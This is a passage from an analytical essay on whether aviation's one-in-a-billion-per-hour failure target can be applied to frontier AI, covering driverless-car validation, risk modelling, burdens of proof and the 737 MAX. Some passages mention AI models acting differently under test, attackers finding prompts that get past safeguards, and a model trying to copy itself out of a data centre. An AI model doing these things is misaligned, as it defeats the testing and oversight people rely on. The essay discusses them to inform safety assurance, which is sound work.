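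Development assurance also has a gap for neural networks, because it traces each requirement to the code that carries it out, and nobody can point to the numbers in a neural network that carry out a particular requirement. EASA's guidance on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) adds a process called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their training and test data represent those conditions, and show that the trained model performs well enough on data it has not seen. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

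The FAA's July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The distinction matters for testing because a system that keeps learning may change after it is tested. The roadmap favours introducing AI gradually. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE were then still drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aviation (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe).

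None of this reduces the three billion hours of testing needed. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by limiting what the network controls, so that a conventional system catches its mistakes before they become catastrophic.

### Driverless cars as a precedent

Car makers have already tried to apply a limit of one in a billion per hour to machine learning. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written for the driving technology company Mobileye, puts the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at one per million hours. It assumes that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, which gives a target of 10^-9 per hour. Aviation standards partly inspired this target, although the paper wrongly describes the aviation figure as the chance that a wing falls off in mid-air.

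"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" estimates that a company would need to drive about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, to validate the target. That estimate is low, because a car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident. Reaching 95% confidence would take 90 billion miles. The paper also argues that any change to the planning software, even a single line, would mean starting again. It argues that simulation would not solve the problem, because a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software may be wrong about how people react to the next.

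Mobileye's engineers instead wrote formal rules for careful driving and designed the planning software so that they could prove it follows them. For sensing, they proposed at least two independent subsystems and concluded that 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough. For example, testers could use about 100,000 hours of data to show that a subsystem misses a danger in no more than one hour out of 30,000. If two subsystems each miss at that rate, and their misses are independent, both will miss in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

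Butler and Finelli said nobody could confirm that redundant systems fail independently. Independence is more plausible for a camera and a radar, which work on different physical principles, than for two programs written to the same specification. But a confusing scene could still make both sensors fail, and 100,000 hours of data would probably not be enough to measure how often that happens.

Driverless cars have since gone into service without meeting Mobileye's standard of proof. Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, under 1% of the 30 billion. At 30 miles an hour, that is about nine million hours. Even if nobody had died in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the fatality rate was below about 3 x 10^-7 per hour, a limit more than 300 times higher than Mobileye's target.

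Waymo's data do strongly support the claim that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out at about three crashes instead of 58, which is enough to measure the difference. The comparison doesn't give a separate figure for deaths, and Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

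Zhao and colleagues show that the amount of test driving needed depends heavily on how safe the assessor already believes the cars to be. A RAND study calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than people would need only 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident of that would need 476 million. The higher confidence might be justified if a car has a simple backup system, built without machine learning, that can bring it safely to a stop.

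Their treatment of software updates is less severe than Mobileye's. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. AI developers replace their models often, and a new model may differ from the last in ways that are hard to predict, so even 80% may be optimistic.

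The quality of the records matters as well as the distance. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that assessors can become extremely overoptimistic if they wrongly treat tests as independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that assessors can also reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they are trying to be cautious, if their records list failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed hazards.

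### What is different about frontier AI?

Failure rates are easier to measure for driving than for frontier models. A crash is usually obvious, the task has clear limits and roads change slowly, but frontier models have none of these advantages.

These models lack separate parts because of how developers make them. Touzet and colleagues explain that an optimisation process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers to fit the training data, and the developers have no blueprint of the result.

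Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's failure rate also depends on the setting in which it is used, and they knew of no way to calculate the rate in one setting from the rate in another. People use the same AI model to write letters, run software and plan laboratory work, and they find new uses after its release, so testers can't draw a representative sample of its uses beforehand.

Deliberate misuse also makes the calculation unreliable. If one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, someone typing prompts at random will almost certainly never find it, but an attacker searches for it, uses it as often as necessary and can share it. The rate in ordinary use is therefore a very poor guide to the rate under attack. Aviation's figure doesn't have this problem because the FAA excludes sabotage.

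A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, as simpler software has. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. If an AI model can tell a test from real use, three billion hours of good behaviour in tests may not indicate anything about what it will do afterwards, and a longer test would not help. Developers can try to make their tests more realistic or examine the model's internal workings, but neither approach gives a failure rate.

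Some failures are hard to recognise even afterwards. Salako and Muhammad describe this problem for a car's safety monitor. When the monitor brakes, nobody sees whether the car would have crashed, so analysts have to reconstruct what might have happened. Reconstruction is much harder when a model refuses to help somebody with a dangerous experiment, because it depends on what that person would have done next.

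Koopman suspects that even in aviation, with a target this low, the failures that matter most are the ones designers did not anticipate. Such failures must be at least as great a concern for AI, which has no agreed list of failures.

### Can risk models supply a number?

Some researchers are trying to estimate AI risk without waiting for failures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) draws on methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering. In the risk modelling that Touzet and colleagues describe, analysts first set out each step from a hazard to the harm, such as the stages of a cyberattack that uses an AI model. They then estimate how likely each step is and how much harm would result, often by questioning experts in a structured way and running simulations on their answers.

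They find that public work on AI so far covers only parts of this. Most of it measures what models can do, which they treat as only an input to a risk estimate. Published scenarios tend to deal with one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually stop short of the final harm. Analysts also tend to overlook dependence between steps, the same weakness that undermined the voting programs.

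If an attack has five steps and experts give each a 10% chance of success, the estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds is one in 100,000. If the true chance for each step is 30%, the attack succeeds about one time in 400. Such a model can't reliably distinguish 10^-9 from 10^-6, though it can show which step most needs a safeguard.

The percentages quoted for human extinction are usually based on even less evidence. In September 2026, after Hubinger's estimate of over 10% had spread widely, the journalist Amanda Shendruk called such numbers "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) contrasts them with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which come from a century of records. The estimates Shendruk lists range from just above zero (Sam Altman of OpenAI) to over 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky).

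Averaging them does not help, Shendruk argues, because it only turns many baseless numbers into one. When the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 169 people in 2022, the highest group median for extinction by 2100 was 4.75%, but individual answers ranged from zero to about 75%. (Shendruk also misreports Hubinger's estimate, turning "within the next decade" into "by 2030".)

Critics are right that nobody has measured these probabilities, but that does not show that the risk is low. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion has no data either, and needs far stronger evidence than someone who puts it at one in ten, just as a lower failure rate takes longer to test.

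Shendruk goes too far in calling the extinction estimates meaningless. Littlewood and Strigini also use probabilities to express degrees of belief, and consider this the natural way to argue about uncertainty. But they insist that a strong belief must have a scientific basis, and few extinction estimates have one.

### What if nobody can measure it?

One could conclude that the aviation figure is useless for AI, or that regulators should refuse approval until developers can produce adequate evidence. Butler and Finelli thought that industries had to either accept a much less demanding limit or give up on proving by experiment that software meets the original one. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini added the option of not deploying the system. They wrote that regulators who choose a looser limit instead should present it as a political decision about acceptable risk, without stretching the technical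 evidence. They also disagreed with people who had cited their work to defend approval without numbers, because they thought it useful for a calculation to show when there are few grounds for confidence.

Aviation's own history makes refusal harder to defend as a general rule. Regulators approved the A320 without proof that its software met the target, and a strict policy of refusal would have kept it on the ground. They had other evidence to go on, including development assurance and backup systems. So the precedent supports withholding approval from AI if developers have nothing comparable to offer. (Who should have to prove what is a separate question.)

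Developers could produce some of that evidence by building systems that are easier to check. *Design for Validation* recommends designing a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on anything engineers can't measure accurately. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear regulators took a similar approach in their 1991 draft guidance, which did not let operators assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed to be safer than that, it had to have separate protection as well.

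Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, apply this idea to systems that use large language models. They suggest that when an error would be serious even if very rare, an independently verified mechanism should stop the system from acting on it. For example, a model might recommend doses for a hospital pump, while a simple circuit keeps the pump from exceeding a safe maximum. Engineers would then have to verify the circuit, which is a much smaller task than verifying the model.

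A simple check works when the dangerous action is easy to define. It is much harder to build one for a model that gradually persuades someone to do something, or that helps with a weapon by answering dozens of harmless-looking questions. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into AI whose safety developers can prove from its design. In all five industries they surveyed, companies combine firm guarantees against the worst events with probabilities for everything else. The researchers say current AI models are too opaque for such guarantees.

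Littlewood and Strigini point out that a mathematical proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may leave out something important about the real ones. In 1993 they thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem that yet qualified. The mathematical guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for AI would need a formal description of harm to people, which is neither a small nor a well-understood problem. A proof that a system can never send certain commands would still be valuable without a failure rate, as long as the list of forbidden commands was complete.

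## Is the number an accident quota or a demand that catastrophe be practically impossible?

If nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate for software, it matters whether the aviation rule depends on a rate. People read the 10^-9 target in two ways. On the quota view, regulators tolerate a certain frequency of disasters, and the figure is the share they allow each failure condition. On the evidence view, regulators want manufacturers to show that nobody should expect the disaster at all, and they use the figure to help judge whether manufacturers have shown this.

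An accident quota would be of little use for AI unless somebody could estimate the probabilities, but regulators could demand convincing evidence of safety even without such estimates.

### What the FAA says the number is for

The FAA takes the evidence view in its 2024 circular. The agency says it uses "extremely improbable" to describe a condition so unlikely that nobody anticipates it in service on any airliner the standard covers. It said nearly the same in 2001. Because the FAA approves one type of aircraft at a time, it asks each manufacturer to answer only for its own type.

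The manufacturer has to combine analysis with engineering judgement to give "convincing evidence" that the condition will not arise. The claim assumes that factories build the aircraft to the approved design and that airlines fly and maintain it according to approved procedures.

In an appendix, the FAA rejects the quota view. The probabilities "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", and manufacturers should use them only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. These include random hardware failures, whose rate a manufacturer can lower with better parts or more frequent checks, but not mistakes in a specification. The calculated probabilities for a whole aircraft therefore leave out many causes of accidents, so their sum would make a poor quota.

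The FAA also says that meeting the 10^-9 figure is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. Suppose a manufacturer calculates a rate of 5 x 10^-10 per hour for loss of all pitch control, but a similar system on another aircraft has lost pitch control once in 500 million hours. If the figure were a quota, the manufacturer could call that event bad luck, since the calculated rate gives a 22% chance of at least one in that time. Under the FAA's approach, the manufacturer would have to explain why the same thing will not happen on the new aircraft.

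The FAA has treated failures in test flights similarly. Its guidance for small aircraft, *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), told manufacturers to find and correct the root cause of any failure during certification flights that could affect safety. They could not use a probability to excuse the failure, because a few test flights are too small a sample.

The FAA does not let manufacturers use probabilities to dismiss a single failure as too implausible to happen.

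For a related 2024 rule on how system failures affect an aircraft's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and Transport Canada asked the FAA to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. The FAA refused, with Boeing's support, and said the exclusion would reduce safety. If the target were purely a quota, the FAA would have had no reason to refuse, because a rare enough failure would fit within the quota even if only one part had to break.

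### A fleet that flies 100 million hours

For a fleet as large as the Boeing 737's, the FAA's words demand more than its number. Smaller fleets are less clear-cut. Suppose that all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours in total, which is roughly what 1,100 aircraft would log in 30 years at 3,000 hours a year. For one catastrophic condition exactly at the limit:

100,000,000 hours x 10^-9 per hour = 0.1 expected events

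The chance that the condition ever occurs is about 9.5%, so an engineer could reasonably say that nobody anticipates it. But if the type has 100 such conditions, the expected number of events is ten, and the chance of avoiding all of them is about 1 in 22,000.

| Total hours flown by the type | Expected events from one condition at the limit | Chance that this condition ever occurs | Expected events from 100 such conditions |
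|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million (Lloyd and Tye's fleet of 100 aircraft, over 30 years) | 0.009 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% | 100 |

At a billion hours, a single condition can meet the numerical limit and still probably occur, so it would fail the verbal requirement.

The evidence view has more trouble with the case of 100 million hours. Each of the 100 predictions that a condition will not occur would be reasonable, yet nine or ten of them would probably be wrong. The verbal requirement, like the number, applies to one condition at a time and doesn't cap the total. To keep the expected total at 0.1, the manufacturer would have to get each condition down to 10^-11 per hour, a hundredth of the limit. "Practically impossible" therefore fairly describes what the FAA wants for each condition, but the limit doesn't guarantee it for the whole aircraft.

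### The case for a quota

The history of the number supports the quota view. British officials started from an accident rate and divided up the part they attributed to aircraft systems. The FAA disclaims accident-rate goals, but in the same circular it calls its numbers "guidelines for acceptable risk".

John Vincent's *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (2021) also presents the figure as a share of an overall objective, but starts from a 1970s rate of roughly four accidents per million hours, four times the rate in the FAA's account. With the same 10% share for systems, regulators reached the limit of one per ten million hours only by asking for an improvement. The two accounts start from different accident rates and reach the same figure, which suggests that people also liked it because it was round.

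The best evidence for the quota view comes from small aircraft. In its 2011 guidance, the FAA took the rate of fatal accidents in poor visibility for light single-engine aircraft, about one per 10,000 hours. It attributed 10% of them to systems and assumed ten catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft:

10^-4 (fatal accidents per flight hour) x 0.1 (share due to systems) ÷ 10 (assumed conditions) = 10^-6

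For these aircraft, "extremely improbable" therefore meant about one in a million per hour, a thousand times the limit for an airliner. The limit tightened in steps for larger and more complex aircraft, reaching 10^-9 for commuter aircraft. The FAA explained that heavier aircraft got a lower limit because they had fewer fatal accidents. It added that aircraft with higher performance, complex systems and considerably more than ten catastrophic conditions might also need lower limits, which makes sense if each limit is a share of a total.

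The verbal definition did not loosen along with the number. ASTM, a standards body, defines "extremely improbable" in its small-aircraft standard F3230 as so unlikely that nobody anticipates the event during the aircraft's entire operational life. But if a light aircraft type flew ten million hours, one failure condition at 10^-6 per hour would occur about ten times, so nobody could call it unanticipated. For small aircraft, at least, the number came from the accident record and does not match the verbal definition.

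EASA's approach to electric air taxis suggests that the number is a demand that catastrophe be practically impossible. Vincent reported in 2021 that EASA planned to apply the 10^-9 limit to air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas. These aircraft had no accident record from which to calculate a quota, so EASA was extending to their passengers the protection airline passengers already had.

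The quota view explains where the number came from and why it differs between classes of aircraft, while the evidence view better describes how the FAA uses it for airliners. Vincent's history suggests how the two came together. An early airworthiness code required designers to guard chain sprockets so that it was "impossible" for the chain to jam, which was a reasonable demand for a simple mechanism. When automatic landing systems arrived in the early 1960s, regulators could no longer write such rules for every part, so they set safety objectives and left designers to show by analysis and testing that they had met them.

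### What each view would require of AI developers

Someone who holds the quota view will want a numerical risk threshold for AI. Touzet and colleagues describe one way such a threshold could work. Regulators would require developers to model the paths from a hazard to the harm, and independent experts would audit the models. Regulators would then compare the estimated risk with a preset limit before certifying a system for deployment.

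The evidence view leads to a burden of proof, under which a developer has to give convincing evidence of safety before release. The two approaches differ most when estimates are poor. Suppose that a regulator limits the chance of catastrophe from a new model to 1 in 100,000, and that experts' estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. Under a quota, the developer could argue for something near the middle of the range and ask for approval. Under a burden of proof, it would first have to rule out the estimates above the limit. (A regulator could get much the same result by applying the threshold to the top of the range.)

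*Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues for a burden of this kind. Because so much is at stake, Bengio wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He finds that people who draw that conclusion often rely on intuition, and that none of them can offer a method for demonstrably controlling even existing general-purpose systems. He was answering arguments in a public debate and did not set out a certification test, so a regulator would still have to decide what counts as "very strong" evidence.

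Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, also put the burden on developers, as does the MIRI essay. Price puts it only on people who want to dismiss the risk.

A burden of proof also depends on who judges the evidence. Bengio warns that when the risks are so uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time. Touzet and colleagues report a related criticism from Nancy Leveson, that people writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Leveson thinks they would do better to try to show that the system is unsafe. A company hoping to release a product has little incentive to do that well, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company do it.

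### Guarantees instead of probabilities

Some researchers want the evidence to include mathematical proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within that model.

Touzet and colleagues compare the guarantees they want for AI with deterministic safety analysis, in which engineers choose a severe but credible accident, make pessimistic assumptions and check whether the system survives. The result is a pass or a fail rather than a probability. For example, a nuclear operator must show that emergency cooling would protect the reactor core after a sudden loss of coolant, even with the worst single failure in a safety system at the same time. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the most critical point of take-off,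 however rarely engines fail.

An AI developer could apply a similar test by assuming that a model tries to copy itself out of a data centre while the main monitoring system is down, then showing that the remaining barriers would stop it. The developer would not need to estimate how likely the model is to try.

A mathematical proof needs a formal description of harm. Bengio, a co-author of the proposal for guarantees, explains that developers cannot write a complete one, so they give the AI an approximation. The gaps may never matter if the AI can easily reach its goal within those limits. Otherwise, optimisation is likely to find a loophole, much as a company's lawyers look for ways to raise profits while obeying the letter of the law. A system could provably satisfy a flawed specification and still cause the harm its developers meant to prevent.

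Pass-or-fail tests can also miss accidents that nobody thought to examine. Touzet and colleagues say that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict accidents like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which involved a cascade of equipment failures and human errors. They say newer probabilistic methods were well suited to this because they can trace thousands of sequences. Developers who replaced risk estimates with guarantees would lose that way of finding dangers, even if they never trusted the estimates.

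### Can anyone prove a general-purpose system safe?

An obvious objection is that nobody can prove a negative about a system that people can use for almost anything. Touzet and colleagues, who want guarantees, accept that AI is so general-purpose that it is difficult to list every path to harm. They also point out that high confidence in an overall safety claim requires even higher confidence in each supporting claim. If an argument rests on ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the developer can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true. To be 99.9% sure of all ten, the developer would have to be 99.99% sure of each.

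Aviation offers a partial answer, because the FAA requires evidence only for an aircraft's approved operations. Certification standards and precedent also limit the severity of the weather that the manufacturer has to consider. AI developers could likewise seek approval for a defined use, such as answering customers' questions without access to other systems, and apply to extend it later. This would not work for a model that anyone can download and alter, since nobody could hold its users to the approved use.

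Developers could also avoid some estimates by assuming that a dangerous condition will occur. When engineers design an aircraft for a particular condition, such as flying on instruments in cloud, the FAA usually has them give that condition a probability of 1. An AI developer could likewise assume that someone will try to get weapons instructions from its model, and show that the attempt would fail. It would not have to estimate how many people will try, but it would still have to show that its safeguards work against methods nobody has thought of yet.

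These replies help with narrow systems much more than with the most capable general ones, which might go years without approval under a strict burden. Bengio would accept something close to that if countries and companies could coordinate perfectly. They could then apply the precautionary principle and avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI that matches human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In practice this would be a ban until the science improves, and a regulator that wants a ban should say so instead of setting a test it expects everyone to fail.

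### What could take the place of redundancy?

Airliners survive many failures because they have redundant systems. A single AI model has no obvious equivalent, since its copies, and even other models trained on similar data, may share its flaws. It is hard to see how a model alone could meet a requirement that no single failure be catastrophic.

But redundancy is only one of 11 design techniques on the FAA's list, and the agency says using just one is rarely enough. Engineers also isolate systems from one another, limit the damage a failure can do, warn the crew and leave margins for conditions nobody foresaw. AI developers can apply several of these techniques to the equipment around a model, as with the circuit that keeps a hospital pump from exceeding a safe dose.

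The FAA requires that no common cause can disable both a part and whatever contains its failure, and AI developers would need the same condition. If the model could change the pump's maximum dose, one fault in the model could defeat both the model and that limit. If the condition is met, containment is a reasonable substitute for redundancy when a model acts through channels that engineers control, but not when its answers are themselves dangerous.

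### The cost of waiting

A strict burden of proof would also delay whatever good AI can do. Bengio accepts that the benefits could be extraordinary, but argues that even medical breakthroughs that quickly doubled life expectancy would not be worth much if they came with a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. He would rather slow down, find a cure for cancer a bit later and use the time for safety research.

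About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in about six million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. On these rough figures, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.075 percentage points.

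Delay might not reduce the risk that much. If one careful developer waits while its rivals carry on, most of the danger remains and people still lose some of the benefits. Bengio recognises this problem, and describes companies and countries as caught in a race that none can stop alone. The case for delay is therefore much stronger if a rule binds every developer than if it binds only a few.

Weighing benefits this way also brings back the need for a probability, if only a rough one. Aviation regulators largely avoid that need because they don't consider how useful a new airliner would be when they decide whether its catastrophic failure conditions are extremely improbable. They can ignore usefulness because passengers still have plenty of other aircraft if one design is rejected. A regulator could likewise ignore the usefulness of an AI model that is only slightly better at what older models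 already do, but not that of a model that could cure a disease no earlier model could.

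## Has the rule kept aircraft safe, and what else was needed?

Flying on a large passenger jet is now very safe. In 2025 Western-built jets made about 35 million commercial flights and had three fatal accidents, or 0.09 per million flights, according to Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). The count leaves out the year's deadliest crash because investigators had not yet classified its cause. In that crash, an Air India Boeing 787 lost engine thrust after take-off and 260 people died. Including it would raise the rate to 0.11.

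It is much harder to say how much the 10^-9 target has contributed to aircraft safety. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes also showed that the target does not protect people when a manufacturer puts a dangerous failure in the wrong severity class.

### What the accident record can show

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. Three fatal accidents works out to a rate of about 4 x 10^-8 per hour, or 5 x 10^-8 with the Air India crash. Today's rate from all causes is lower than the 10^-7 that the British allowed for Concorde's systems alone.

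A single year is a small sample, but the longer trend is consistent with it. Boeing finds that the fatal accident rate per departure was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts propeller aircraft with turbine engines, and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025. Airbus compares four generations of jets using ten-year averages.

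| Generation | First in service | Typical technology | Fatal accidents per million flights (latest average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 |

These figures are not enough to confirm that a particular failure condition meets the 10^-9 target. By Boeing's count, jets have flown 1,969 million hours since 1959. If all those jets had shared one catastrophic failure condition that occurred at exactly the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour, it would have happened about twice. Real failure conditions are specific to aircraft types, which have each flown far fewer hours. If a type flies 100 million hours and a condition never occurs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 3 x 10^-8 per hour, which is 30 times the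 limit.

Accident statistics also sort causes too crudely for this purpose. In its regional tables, Boeing attributes 5 of the 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025 to the failure of a system or component, including engines. These include the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash. The Lion Air crash involved the same software and the same kind of sensor fault, but it must be in another category, because the tables list no such failure for Asian and Pacific airlines.

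The trend also doesn't show how much the rule contributed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the fatal accident rate fell from over 35 per million departures in 1959 to under 5 in 1969. That was before the FAA put probabilistic terms in section 25.1309. The rate has since fallen by a further factor of about 50, so the rule may well have helped, but much else changed in those years.

Some of the biggest safety gains came from reducing accidents that a limit on equipment failures does little to prevent. Airbus reports that crews flew aircraft into the ground while still in control of them 87% less often in third-generation jets than in second-generation ones. It credits navigation displays and terrain warnings for the drop. Airlines also began training crews to work together better, and this training became standard in the 1980s.

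The rule has a better claim to some of the credit for fly-by-wire. Airbus says that loss-of-control accidents fell by 91% between the third and fourth generations, because computers now stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. Regulators had to be satisfied that those computers were dependable before they could let them do so. (Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.)

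### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it first approved in 1967. The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, describes MCAS's original design in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). When the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

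The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false reading from just one could trigger MCAS. Boeing could certify this arrangement because the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, and Boeing had classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic.

Boeing based its classification on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately relieve any heavy force on the controls and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. It used the same assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

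Boeing checked pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time. The test pilots therefore faced a much clearer problem than the crews who later died.

Boeing also had a warning from its own tests. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a November 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS operation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing later recorded four seconds as a typical reaction time. It repeated the test pilot's slower result in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA.

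In December 2015 a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS malfunction. Boeing kept the single-sensor design. The following March it extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots assess the change in a simulator and left the classification at "major". A few hours after managers approved that redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

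On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely.

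Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, after its left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than its right. The NTSB says the recorded data are consistent with the crew switching off the stabiliser motor, as the previous Lion Air crew had. But MCAS had already tilted the aircraft nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. Shortly before impact the motor appears to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

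### A wrong classification, not a wrong number

Nobody calculated whether MCAS would cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours. Boeing did not have to, because it had put the failure in a class with a limit of around 10^-5 per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 300 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have nine such failures annually.

If the failure had been classified as catastrophic, Boeing could not have let a single sensor trigger it, even if no one had calculated its probability. Without that classification, tightening the catastrophic limit to one in a trillion would have made no difference, because the limit would not have applied to it.

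The scheme itself is partly to blame, though, because its requirements all depend on how a failure is classified, and it lets manufacturers assume that pilots respond correctly. If a sensor fault triggered MCAS once in 100,000 hours and one crew in 100 reacted too slowly, the aircraft would crash at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, 100 times the limit. The safety assessment would not include that figure, because engineers do not assign crews a failure rate.

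A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined how the FAA had missed the problem. Its report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier configuration and had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed. Separate groups within the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments.

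The FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016, according to the House committee. The panel pointed out that most aviation authorities delegate such work and that doing so is not unsafe in itself. It objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as proof that the regulations were flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months. The panel was less sure about compliance, because the documents were too fragmented to assess it easily. But it agreed that following every rule doesn't guarantee safety, particularly when complex systems interact in unforeseen ways.

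### What changed in 2020 and 2024

The aircraft was the easiest part to fix. Before the MAX flew again, the FAA reviewed issues including MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser (FAA, 2022). Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which dealt mainly with information and oversight. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the review of a safety assessment for critical design features, and it must approve the individual employees who do certification work on its behalf. The FAA later proposed more detailed rules that would require manufacturers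 to update their certification plans with safety-critical information.

The law also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and managing hazards before they cause an accident. The resulting rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), draws partly on the international panel's recommendations.

The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations, dating from 1999 to 2014, that led to its August 2024 revision of section 25.1309. One of them called for a reliably redundant rudder system. The revision's main addition, the limits on latent failures, would not have caught the MCAS problem, because the sensor faults set off warnings almost immediately. The accompanying guidance is more relevant to MCAS, since it responds to a 2014 recommendation that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments.

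None of these reforms changed the one-in-a-billion figure. Congress and the FAA focused on who knows about a dangerous system, who checks the assumptions and who can object.

### Downer's explanation for safe jetliners

John Downer, who studies risk and regulation at the University of Bristol, doubts that better assessments could ever be enough. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that engineers cannot know from tests and calculations that a complex machine is as reliable as the aviation target requires.

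Part of the argument is that every test differs from real service, so somebody has to judge that the differences don't matter. For example, engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine to see if it survives. They have to decide how many birds to use, how heavy the birds should be and how fast to fire them, and a flock over a real airport may not match those choices. More tests would reduce the doubt about such judgments, but could never reduce it to one in a billion.

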